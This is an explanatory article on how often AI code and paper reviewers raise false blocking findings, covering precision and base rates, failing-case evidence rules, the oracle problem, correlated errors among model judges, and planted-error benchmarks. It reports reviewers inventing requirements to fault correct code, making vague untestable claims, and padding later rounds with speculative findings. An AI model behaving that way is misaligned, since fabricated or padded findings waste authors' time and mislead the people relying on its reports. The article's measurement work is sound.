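# Error rates of automated AI reviewers and requirements for reproducible evidence of failure

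## Automated reviewers, blocking findings and failing cases

An automated reviewer is a language model, alone or as an agent with tools, that examines a code change or a research paper and reports defects. Each defect it claims to have found is called a finding. Programmers have long read colleagues' changes before they join the shared code, and scientists have long read manuscripts before a journal or conference accepts them. Language models now do some of both, and their verdicts have begun to carry formal weight. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an announcement from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes a setting that lets GitHub's automated reviewer, Copilot, submit an approval that counts toward the number a change needs. The setting is off by default.

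Findings can be mistaken, and someone has to spend time reading, checking and rebutting each mistaken one. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, warn that repeated false alarms quickly erode developers' trust in a tool, and argue that a useful tool should therefore supply something a developer can run. Some organisations go further and adopt an evidence requirement, a rule that a finding may block only if it comes with a failing case. A failing case is an input and a procedure that anyone can rerun to see the claimed failure. For a security flaw, people call it a proof of concept.

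### What a reviewer receives and returns

On GitHub and similar services, developers submit code changes as pull requests, which are sets of edits they ask to merge into the main copy of the code. The edits alone are called the diff. A reviewer may also get the rest of the repository, which matters because a line that looks wrong in the diff may be right given a function in another file.

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation of one commercial reviewer, describes several agents that examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks the candidate findings against how the code behaves, and the service posts those that pass as comments on specific lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. GitHub says a Copilot review usually takes under 30 seconds. These are very different amounts of checking,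 so there is no reason to expect an error rate measured on one product to apply to another.

A finding normally has a location and a description of what goes wrong there, and often a severity. Anthropic's service tags findings as "Important" (a bug the author should fix before merging), "Nit" (a minor issue) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that was in the code before the change).

A reviewer of research papers receives a manuscript, sometimes with its data and code, and returns written comments, perhaps with a score or a recommendation to accept or reject. It may report a wrong equation, a missing control or a table that contradicts the text. Many such findings are harder to check by running code, and a manuscript seldom comes with a test suite.

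### How a finding becomes a block

A blocking finding stops work from going forward until someone fixes or dismisses it, while an advisory finding lets work continue. The team's repository settings largely determine which kind a finding is, so the same comment can be advisory in one project and blocking in another.

A reviewer can block a merge most directly through its verdict. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three verdicts: comment, approve and request changes. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes is purely informational unless the repository has a rule that requires pull requests. Where that rule exists and the reviewer has write access, nobody can normally merge until the same reviewer approves. If that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the blocking review, according to GitHub's *About protected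 branches*. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, has an option that lets the reviewer request changes, but it is off by default. A team that turns it on can set a minimum severity of "major" or "critical" for blocking, and findings below that level stay advisory. If the team sets no minimum, any finding that calls for action blocks the merge, however small.

The second route is a status check, a result that an automated system attaches to a version of the code, for instance after running the tests. GitHub's *Status checks* lists success, failure and neutral among the possible results. A repository can require particular checks before a merge, but a neutral result satisfies the requirement just as success does, so a team can require an automated reviewer's check without any of its findings blocking the merge. Anthropic's reviewer always returns neutral. According to Cursor's *Bugbot*,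 the documentation of another commercial reviewer, that tool returns neutral by default when it finds problems but can be set to return failure. Teams can also write a script that fails the build based on the number of findings at each severity, which Anthropic publishes in machine-readable form.

An unresolved comment thread can also block a merge. Some repositories require someone to mark every conversation on a pull request as resolved first, so a comment about a variable name blocks the change just as a report of data loss does, although resolving the thread takes only one click.

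In paper review, the closest equivalent to a blocking finding is a recommendation to reject. It blocks a paper only if an editor or program committee follows it, or if an automated research pipeline stops when the score is low.

A false block is a blocking finding raised against work that does not have the claimed defect. A confirmed catch is a finding that a person, a fix or a test has shown to be a real defect.

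### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an automated reviewer examines 100 changes, 20 of which have a real defect, and that whenever it blocks a defective change, it has named the actual defect. These numbers are invented.

| | Change has a real defect | Change is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocks it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Reviewer lets it pass | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

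The base rate, the share of changes that had a defect before any review, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer finds, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision, the share of the reviewer's flags that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is 10 out of 25, or 40%. The false-positive rate, the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags, is the same 10 changes out of 80, or 12.5%.

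The last two figures are both correct, but they measure different things. The 12.5% is how often the reviewer blocks sound code, and the 40% is the figure to use when judging whether to believe a particular block.

The table counts changes, but many studies count findings, and one review can contain a dozen. The false-positive rate for findings has no obvious denominator, because nobody can list all the defects that a piece of code does not have. Researchers can still calculate precision. To calculate recall, they need a reference set of known defects to score the findings against. If that set is incomplete, the recall figure leaves out the unlisted defects, and a reviewer that finds one of them is marked as raising a false alarm.

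Papers use the names of error rates inconsistently. Some use "false-positive rate" for the share of flags that were wrong, which is the false discovery rate. For the reviewer in the table above, that is 40% rather than 12.5%. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 41 suspected bugs to engineers, who confirmed 8, and they call the resulting 19.5% a "true positive rate". That term usually means recall, but the 41 are flags, so the figure is precision. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) ask a model whether code meets its requirement and treat "yes" as the positive answer, so rejecting correct code is a false negative and accepting buggy code is a false positive. By their definitions, the reviewer in the table would have a false-negative rate of 12.5% and a false-positive rate of 25%. These definitions are statistically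 valid, but a reader who compares their false-positive rates with those in other papers will be comparing missed bugs with false alarms.

### Four kinds of unwelcome finding

A developer who complains about noise may mean any of four things, only one of which is a factual error.

The reviewer's claim may be false. For example, it may report that a loop stops one item too early when the loop is correct. In some of the rejections of correct code that Jin and Chen collected, the reviewer invented a requirement and then faulted the code for breaking it.

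A reviewer may correctly report a failure that cannot currently occur in use. For example, a function crashes if it receives an empty list, but its only caller checks for an empty list first. Whether this deserves a fix depends on what might call the function later, and reasonable programmers disagree about it.

The claim may be true but too minor to block. For example, the reviewer may point out that a search through a list is slow, even though the list never holds more than ten entries.

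Some claims are too vague to confirm or refute. For example, "This could cause a race condition under load" doesn't specify the load, the sequence of events or the wrong result. Jin and Chen found many rejections like this, with claims of broken logic but no testable counterexample.

The slow search and the empty list will count as successes in a study that scores findings based only on whether they are true, but probably as failures in one that scores them based on whether the developer changed the code. The second study will report a lower precision for the same reviewer on the same changes.

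### What counts as a failing case

What Qi and colleagues call an executable witness consists of a concrete input and a test harness. The harness is code that sets up the required environment, calls the relevant function and exposes an observable failure, such as a crash or a violated assertion (a condition that the test requires to hold). Knowing a bug's location and type is not enough to write an executable witness, because the writer must also work out what state the program must be in and which calls, in which order, lead to the faulty line.

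A failing test proves little by itself, because a missing library or a misspelt file name can also make a test fail. The definition therefore requires a second run on a version of the code where the test should pass. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) give a notation for this in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. Each revision R of the code has a parent, Parent(R), which is the version the change started from, and a test t may build, pass or fail on either.

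For a regression, meaning behaviour that worked until the change broke it, a test t is a failing case if it fails on the change R and passes on Parent(R). *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of the field, uses the function `isLeapYear` as an example throughout. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. If a programmer tidies the function and accidentally removes that exception, a test that calls `isLeapYear(1900)` and expects `false` passes on the parent and fails on the change.

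When a bug predates the change under review, a test for it fails on both the parent version and the new one, so a failing case here means a test that fails on the buggy version and passes on a repaired one. Studies of historical bugs already have the repaired version. A reviewer of live code usually doesn't, so someone must write the fix before anyone can check that the test passes with it.

The comparison with the parent commit that identifies a regression is not available for a new feature, because the parent does not contain the feature and a test for it may not even build there. Flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, do not qualify as failing cases in any of these situations until someone has determined the conditions under which they fail.

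Requiring a failing case filters out some of the four kinds of unwelcome finding better than others. It should remove most claims that nobody can settle, because they contain nothing to run, and many false claims. It is less effective against unreachable defects, because a test can call the function directly with the empty list that no real caller would pass and make it crash. Minor defects can also have valid failing cases.

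### The oracle problem

A failing test shows that the program's behavior differs from what the test expects, but the expectation may be wrong. Suppose the reviewer wrongly treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year and writes a test that requires `isLeapYear(1900)` to return `true`. The test will fail on correct code for anyone who runs it.

The second run catches that mistake because the test also fails on the parent. It does not rule out failures caused by intentional changes. For example, a shop might deliberately lower its threshold for free delivery from $50 to $40. A test that expects a delivery charge on a $45 order then passes on the old version and fails on the new one, which meets both halves of the definition of a regression even though there is no bug. Becker and colleagues call any failure on the new version a weak catch, and a failure that reveals a real bug a strong catch.

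In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the correct behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable one. Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what one would cite as the authority for a verdict. They distinguish seven such sources, each of which could be used to judge the answer for 1900.

| Source of authority | What one would point to | Where it can go wrong |
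|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written rule for leap years | The document may be mistaken or out of date |
| Earlier version | The answer before the change | It treats an intended change as a fault |
| Current code and its tests | What the function returns today | It accepts any bug already present |
| Separate implementation | The answer from another calendar library | Both may share an error, above all if one model wrote both |
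| A person | The judgement of someone who knows the program | That person has to be available, and right |
| Crashes and malformed output | The program stopped with an error | It cannot detect a wrong answer that looks normal |
| The model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | No one can inspect the basis of the verdict |

Mughal and Bilal note that their ranking of sources by trustworthiness is conceptual, not measured, and that a bad specification can be worth less than a well-tested rival program. Still, the differences between sources matter when an author contests a block. A crash leaves the least to dispute, apart from whether the input could ever occur. When the oracle is an earlier version of the program, the dispute is over whether the author meant to change the behaviour, and the author is usually the person who knows. A test based on the model's own knowledge can look exactly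 like one that encodes a written rule. Just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed describe oracles that use no specification. These oracles can work on undocumented code, but they leave less to appeal to when someone disputes the result.

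## Calculating false blocks per confirmed catch

A reviewer's precision depends on how often the changes it receives are defective, as well as on its own accuracy. In the invented table of 100 changes, one in five was defective and 60% of the blocks were right. If the same reviewer, with the same error rates, works for a team where one change in fifty is defective, only about 11% of its blocks will be right.

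### Precision from the base rate

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, all counted over changes. A share b of the changes is defective and the reviewer catches r of those, so catches make up br of all changes. The remaining 1 − b are sound and the reviewer blocks f of those, so false blocks make up (1 − b)f. Precision is the catches divided by all blocks:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

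Dividing the false blocks by the catches gives a figure that is easier to picture:

false blocks per catch = ((1 − b) / b) × (f / r)

The factor (1 − b) / b depends only on the team's code, and f / r depends only on the reviewer. Two reviewers with fixed error rates will therefore rank the same way at any base rate, even if neither is usable when the base rate is low.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this formula to software that watches a computer system's logs for break-ins. The example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector misses nothing and raises a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. At one false alarm per 1,000 innocent records, about 98% of its alarms are false. Cutting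 the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, lowering the share of true alarms from 66% to 58% at the lower false-alarm rate. The detection rate cannot exceed 100%, whereas false-alarm rates can differ between systems by a factor of a thousand, and Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for these systems.

Defective code changes are far more common than break-ins, so the effect is milder in code review. It is still large at the base rates that reviewers of papers face. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models spot fabricated or garbled references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. If 30% of entries were bad, 72% of its flags would be right. If 2% were bad, a loose estimate for a conference, 11% would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer than half of the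 bad entries but wrongly flagged only 5% of the good ones, so its precision at 2% would be higher, at 16%. A simple checker that only looked up each reference's identifier wrongly flagged 4.3% of the good entries, but it caught so few bad ones that its precision at 2% would be 9%. More than half of the benchmark's entries were bad, so precision measured on it would be a poor guide to precision at a real conference.

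### A worked example

In this example, a reviewer with a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 10% checks 1,000 changes, 50 of which are defective. The numbers are assumed, not measured from any product. As before, we assume that whenever the reviewer blocks a defective change, it has named the actual defect and someone then confirms it.

The reviewer catches 36 of the 50 defects and also blocks 95 of the 950 sound changes. Of its 131 blocks, 27% are correct, and there are 2.6 false blocks per confirmed catch. Perfect recall would lower this ratio to 1.9, while halving the false-positive rate would lower it to 1.3.

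The next calculation adds an evidence requirement and assumes that the reviewer can produce a failing case for 69% of its true findings and 5% of its false ones. Both figures are assumptions, though researchers have begun to measure the first. The second is above zero because a test can encode a wrong expectation, like the one that treats 1900 as a leap year.

| | Every finding may block | Only findings with a failing case may block |
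|---|---|---|
| Confirmed catches | 36 | 25 |
| Missed defects | 14 | 25 |
| False blocks | 95 | 5 |
| Precision | 27% | 84% |
| Recall | 72% | 50% |
| False blocks per catch | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The rule avoids about 90 false blocks and loses about 11 catches, or roughly eight false blocks avoided for each catch lost. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed defect does less than about eight times as much harm as a false block. If an author needs an hour to rebut a false block, the average missed defect would have to do less harm than the loss of a working day.

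That break-even point is very sensitive to the base rate. It equals the false blocks per catch multiplied by 0.95 / 0.31, the share of false findings without a failing case divided by the share of true findings without one. Keeping everything else in the example fixed gives:

| Base rate | Precision without the rule | Precision with the rule | The rule pays if a missed defect costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
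| 1% | 7% | 50% | 42 false blocks |
| 5% | 27% | 84% | 8 false blocks |
| 10% | 44% | 92% | 3.8 false blocks |
| 20% | 64% | 96% | 1.7 false blocks |

So the rule suits a team whose changes are mostly sound. Where one change in five is defective, most blocks are correct even without the rule, and it mainly loses catches. The result also depends on the reviewer being able to build a failing case for 69% of its true findings. If it could do so for only 30%, the rule would lose 25 catches instead of 11, and at a 5% base rate the break-even point would fall from eight to 3.6.

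Kim and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff by looking up the title of each reference in three databases. Flagging a reference if any one database lacked it caught 83.5% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 72.9% of the good ones. Flagging only if all three lacked it caught 25.1% and wrongly flagged 4.9%. The stricter rule kept about 30% of the true flags and 7% of the false ones. The catches it lost were not a random sample. If a reference has a real title but the wrong venue, the databases contain the title, so a search for missing titles can't detect the error. The equivalent in code might be a fault that appears only under unusual timing, which is hard to reproduce in a short test. If defects that are hard to demonstrate are also more harmful, missing the 11 lost catches does more harm than missing 11 average defects.

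The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it assumes that authors take every block seriously, however many have been false. Axelsson had no experiments on this from computer security, but inferred from studies of people who run power stations and other plants that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. In the example, nearly three-quarters of the blocks are false. If authors became careless and dismissed 31% of the true blocks along with the false ones, the unrestricted reviewer would have the same 25 catches as the restricted one, but 90 more false blocks.

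### Advisory findings and the cost of a failing case

The calculation so far assumes that the 101 findings without a failing case are discarded. A team could instead post them as advisory comments. Suppose authors act on half of the true comments, and a false comment does a fifth as much harm as a false block. The rule then loses only five or six catches and saves the equivalent of 72 false blocks, so the break-even point rises from eight to about 13.

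This depends on authors reading the comments, 89% of which are wrong. If authors act on only one true comment in ten, the break-even point is about seven, which is worse than discarding the comments, because everyone has to read them and almost nobody benefits. Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend something similar for references, with the tool passing an entry to a person instead of flagging it when only one database lacks it. That seems sensible when the person's job is to check references, but less obviously so when the person is a programmer who wants to merge a change.

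The reviewer also has to try to build a failing case for each of the 131 findings, since it doesn't know which are true. If each attempt takes a tenth as much effort as a false block, and the team discards findings without a failing case, the break-even point falls from eight to about seven. If each attempt takes half as much effort as a false block, it falls to about two. Above about 70%, the rule is a net loss even if missed defects do no harm. This may not matter if the attempts use only machine time, but a person who has to set up a database and three services before the test will run can easily spend longer than it would take to rebut the finding. However, a good failing case saves the author the work of reproducing the bug, and the team can keep it as a test.

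### When a finding should block

The same two costs give a rule for a single finding. Let p be the probability that the defect is real. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and letting the change through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when the first is smaller, which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general threshold for choosing between two classes when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the simpler form used here, in which correct decisions have no cost.

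If a missed defect does four times as much harm as a false block, the threshold for blocking is 20%. If it does 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 5%, and the reviewer should block many changes that are probably sound. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

In the worked example, a finding with a failing case is real 84% of the time, and one without is real 11% of the time. At 11%, blocking breaks even when a missed defect does as much harm as eight false blocks, as calculated earlier. If a missed defect does more harm than that, every finding should block. If it does between a fifth and eight times the harm of a false block, only findings with a failing case should. Without failing cases, every finding has the same 27% chance of being real, so the team can only block on all of them or none. Blocking on all of them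 is then worth it only if a missed defect does more than 2.6 times the harm of a false block.

C_miss is easy to get wrong. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline, and cites a published table of loan costs that breaks this rule. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would not, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. In code review, the same mistake would be to include the whole cost of repairing a defect in C_miss. The author has to repair the defect after a correct block too, so C_miss should include only the extra cost of finding it later.

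The threshold also requires a reliable p, which a reviewer's stated confidence may not provide. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-positive rate of the main group of language models, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 4 points. If only the ordering of the scores is reliable, one can instead try different cut-offs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost, as Ling and Sheng describe.

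Even accurate confidence goes wrong when the base rate changes. Elkan proves how to correct for this, provided that nothing else about the defective and sound items has changed. Suppose a reviewer's "80% sure" was accurate on a test set where half the changes were defective. On a project where 5% are defective, the same finding has only a 17% chance of being real. (The odds of 4 to 1 shrink by a factor of 19, because sound changes now outnumber defective ones 19 to 1.)

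### Repeated review

A reviewer may run again each time the author updates a change. If each round has an independent 10% chance of flagging a sound change, five rounds would falsely block 41% of sound changes at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). In the example, that is 389 sound changes, compared with 95 in a single round. With the evidence requirement, the false-positive rate per round is 0.5%, and five rounds would flag about 2.5% of sound changes.

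If errors were independent across reviews, a team could also run five reviews of the same version and block only when at least three agreed. That rule would block 0.9% of sound changes and catch 86% of defects. Precision would be 84%, the same as with the evidence requirement, and recall would be far higher, so the team would have little reason to require failing cases.

Language models' errors are not independent, though. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The paper estimates that the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives 3.51 for a different panel of ten, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors. These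 models were grading answers, not reviewing code, so the exact figures may not carry over. But *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a shared error in a search for security flaws. Ten agents unanimously confirmed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL because they had all made the same wrong assumption about what happens after a decryption step. Another agent then refuted the claim by compiling the library and running three test cases.

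When errors overlap like this, repeated rounds tend to flag the same correct changes. The share flagged at least once is then below 41%, and would stay at 10% if the overlap were complete. However, contributors whose changes are repeatedly flagged are worse off, because neither another review nor a vote will clear those changes.

The work under review also changes between rounds. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) examines logs from a workflow in which a reviewer agent checks specifications, plans and task lists. In six cases, the reviewer reported no blocking findings in one round, then reported some in the revised version. A revision can introduce a defect, but a reviewer can also miss a defect the first time or report a nonexistent one the second time, and a count of findings can't distinguish these cases.

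Fixing defects lowers the base rate, which makes later rounds less precise even if the reviewer performs just as well. Once authors have fixed the 36 defects caught in the example, 14 of the 1,000 changes are still defective. A second round with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch ten of them and raise 99 false blocks, or nearly ten per catch. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the defects that survived the first round are likely to be harder to detect.

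Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested a second round of review with no fixes in between. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, each with five planted errors. Adding a second review in a fresh session, with no information from the first, raised recall from 53% to 62%. It found 0.43 more real errors per piece and made 4.47 more false reports, again about ten for each real error. Precision fell from 30% to 17%, partly because the scoring counts a repeated report of a real error against the reviewer. With repeats excluded, it fell from 34% to 24%.

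Song attributes the noise to pressure to report something after the easy errors are gone. That explanation fits the versions where the second reviewer saw the earlier questions better than it fits the fresh session, which could not know what the first one had found. In one of those versions, a second round on a piece of code produced seven new findings. One was genuine, and the rest included style suggestions and speculation about performance. Some reviewers who saw the author's answers started criticising the answers instead of the work. In a pilot on ten pieces, telling reviewers not to do this only reduced false findings from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

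## Reviewers of research papers tested on planted errors and clean copies

Song could tell real errors from false reports because the errors had been planted for the study. Many tests of automated reviewers on research papers work the same way. Researchers introduce an error into a number, equation or claim in a real paper and see whether the reviewer reports it. The planted errors serve as the reference set, so recall is easy to calculate. To count false alarms, researchers can also run the reviewer on the unaltered paper, called a clean copy, and check which errors it reports.

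In a small early test, Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Xi, Rao and colleagues add in *FLAWS* (2025) that the models did worse when asked for a general review than when told to look for errors.

### Thirty preprints and 357 planted errors

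*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed test. It used 15 astrophysics papers from a single day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from a single day in July. All were preprints, which authors make public before peer review, and none was longer than 20 pages. Both days were after the training data cutoff of every model tested, so the models should not have been trained on the original papers.

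For each paper, the team made one clean copy and three altered copies. Every altered copy has four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general issue", such as a contradiction between two sections. Each error is subtle, clear or blatant, and each combination of type and severity occurs once per paper. One astrophysics paper had too few equations to alter, so the astrophysics papers contain 177 planted errors and the machine learning papers contain 180.

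One paper reports a speed-up of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. A clear numerical error planted in it changes the 4 minutes to 6, which no longer fits the other two numbers. A blatant numerical error changes 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in an abstract, while a table in the same paper still lists 14. A subtle citation error changes a result quoted from another paper from 14.3% to 16.5%, and a reader can confirm the error only by looking up the quoted paper. The subtle general issues include writing "affect" for "effect".

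A language model proposed each edit. A program then checked that the text to be replaced occurred exactly once and that the altered paper still compiled. These checks ensure that the edit is in the paper, but not that it introduces an error.

The team tested twelve reviewers. Six were single calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Two used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and fetch papers, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available reviewers: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and two small open models trained for the task. The twelfth, Skepthical, is the team's own system. It sends the paper to separate modules for the four types of error, and these modules look up cited papers and check some claims with computer algebra or code. The long instructions used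 in the other tests came from Skepthical.

A panel of three models from different companies decided by majority vote whether each review had reported each planted error. All three agreed 93.5% of the time in the first round. One of the researchers judged all the reviews of one astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The panel may therefore slightly overcount detections, though this check covered only one paper.

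### Detection by system and type

The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each reviewer caught, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
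| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
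| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / not run | 53 / not run | 50 / not run | 51 / not run | 41 / not run |

The two small models caught under 3% of the planted errors in both fields. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 5 to 9 percentage points for most totals and often more than 10 for a single error type.

Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught about five times as many errors as Gemini. The long prompt narrowed the gap, mainly by helping the weaker models. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that contains little more than the names of the four types of error and an example of each. With it, a single call to GPT-5.5 caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score of Skepthical, a system that costs about $2.40 per paper.

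Skepthical's clearest advantage was on astrophysics citations, where it caught 47% of the errors and nothing else in the table exceeded 27%. Claude Code could have looked up the cited papers too, but according to its logs it never did. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned enough of the literature to recognise a misquoted paper.

The detection rate did not always rise with severity. For general issues in machine learning, the reviewers caught 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors were things like typos, which are easier to spot than a mismatch between the methods and the results. The totals in the table therefore include some errors too minor to delay a paper.

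*FLAWS* tests reviewers only on errors that invalidate a paper's main claims. Xi and colleagues had language models plant 713 of these errors in papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, and filtered out the trivial ones. Each model tested ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT 5 did best, with the planted error in its top three passages 19% of the time and in its top ten 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had it in its top ten 21.5% of the time. These models are older than those in the table, and the task is harder because the model must point to the right passage. Still, a reviewer that catches most planted errors of all kinds may do much worse on the ones that would justify a block. Xi and colleagues did not count false alarms, but if a paper has one error, a model that always lists ten passages will list mostly sound ones.

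Different reviewers often catch different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best of several systems caught 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Zubeldia and colleagues similarly found that the citation and number errors caught by Skepthical and by Claude Code with the long prompt overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Running several reviewers therefore looks like an inexpensive way to raise recall, but Litvak did not measure how many false alarms this would add.

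### False alarms on the clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of a reviewer's findings on the clean copies that the judges call clearly false. This is a false discovery rate, so it can't be used as f in the formula for precision.

Two counting choices lower the rate. GPT-4.1 first removed tentative points and matters of interpretation from each review, leaving only definite claims of error. The judges then classed each claim as confirmed, false or ambiguous. Ambiguous claims count towards the total but not as false, so a reviewer that makes many claims nobody can settle gets a lower rate, even though an author whose paper was blocked would still have to answer them.

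Excluding the two small models, all nine reviewers had rates below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of the nine had rates below 10%, and the other three were the single models with the long prompt. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. The next table gives the other systems' rates by prompt, with astrophysics first.

| Reviewer | One sentence | 471 words | Long prompt |
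|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% / 5.9% | 19.3% / 10.9% | 5.2% / 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% / 9.2% | 17.1% / 21.4% | 3.4% / 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% / 3.5% | 27.3% / 21.4% | 5.6% / 22.7% |
| Claude Code | 7.4% / 7.4% | 16.7% / 12.0% | 3.5% / 6.8% |

The team's summary that most systems stay below 10% does not cover the middle column, where every figure is above 10%, including the one for the GPT-5.5 set-up that matched Skepthical on detection. In astrophysics, most of the extra false findings were about mathematics, possibly because the 471-word prompt includes instructions to look for mathematical errors but little guidance on how to check them.

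The share of a reviewer's findings that are false can also rise while it makes fewer false findings. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 findings with the one-sentence prompt, 12 of them false (9.2%), and 69 with the long prompt, 9 of them false (13.0%). The share rose because the long prompt mostly removed general findings, which are rarely wrong.

In the pooled results of the stronger systems, 3% of general findings were false, compared with 30% of mathematical findings in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematical findings made up half of all false findings in both fields. Yet GPT-5.5 with the long prompt caught 91% of the mathematical errors planted in the machine-learning papers. Every altered copy of those papers contained a mathematical error, and presumably far fewer of the clean copies did. A team that saw only the detection score would not know that mathematical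 findings are often wrong on ordinary papers.

The panel judged findings on clean copies less reliably than it judged detections of known errors. Votes between any two judges correlated at 0.90 or more on whether a review had reported a known error, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a general finding on a clean copy was false. No person checked any of these verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical findings, so Skepthical's reports of errors in equations were checked by part of the same system. The team found no sign that judges favour reviews written by models from their own company, but tested this only for detection.

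GPT-5.5 with the long prompt raised nine false findings in 15 clean papers, or 0.6 per paper, so at most nine of the papers had any. For a rough estimate of how this would affect authors, assume that one paper in ten has a single error serious enough to block it, and that the reviewer catches 81% of these, its overall detection rate in machine learning. Over 1,000 papers, it would catch 81 serious errors and raise 600 false findings, or about seven per catch. Skepthical raised four false findings on the same clean papers and had a 77% detection rate, which would give about 3.5 per catch. Counts of nine and four are too small to support strong conclusions about the difference.

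### Neutral edits and repaired code

Papers with edits that leave the content unchanged can also serve as a control. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) made two kinds of edit to 133 accepted papers. The first damaged the reasoning, for example by changing a claim that a method beats certain rivals into a claim that it beats all existing models. The second changed only the spelling, the layout or the voice of the verbs. If a reviewer notices bad reasoning, the first kind should change its reviews more than the second.

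For every reviewer tested, the study found no significant difference between reviews of flawed papers and reviews of clean copies in how many comments concerned soundness, how positive the review was or what score it gave. To confirm that these measures could detect a difference, the study also tested an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score, and the measures did detect it. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, were older and mostly smaller than those in the Zubeldia test, so the result may no longer hold. The study also asked for general reviews, which Liu and Shah had already found to be a poor way to get models to report errors.

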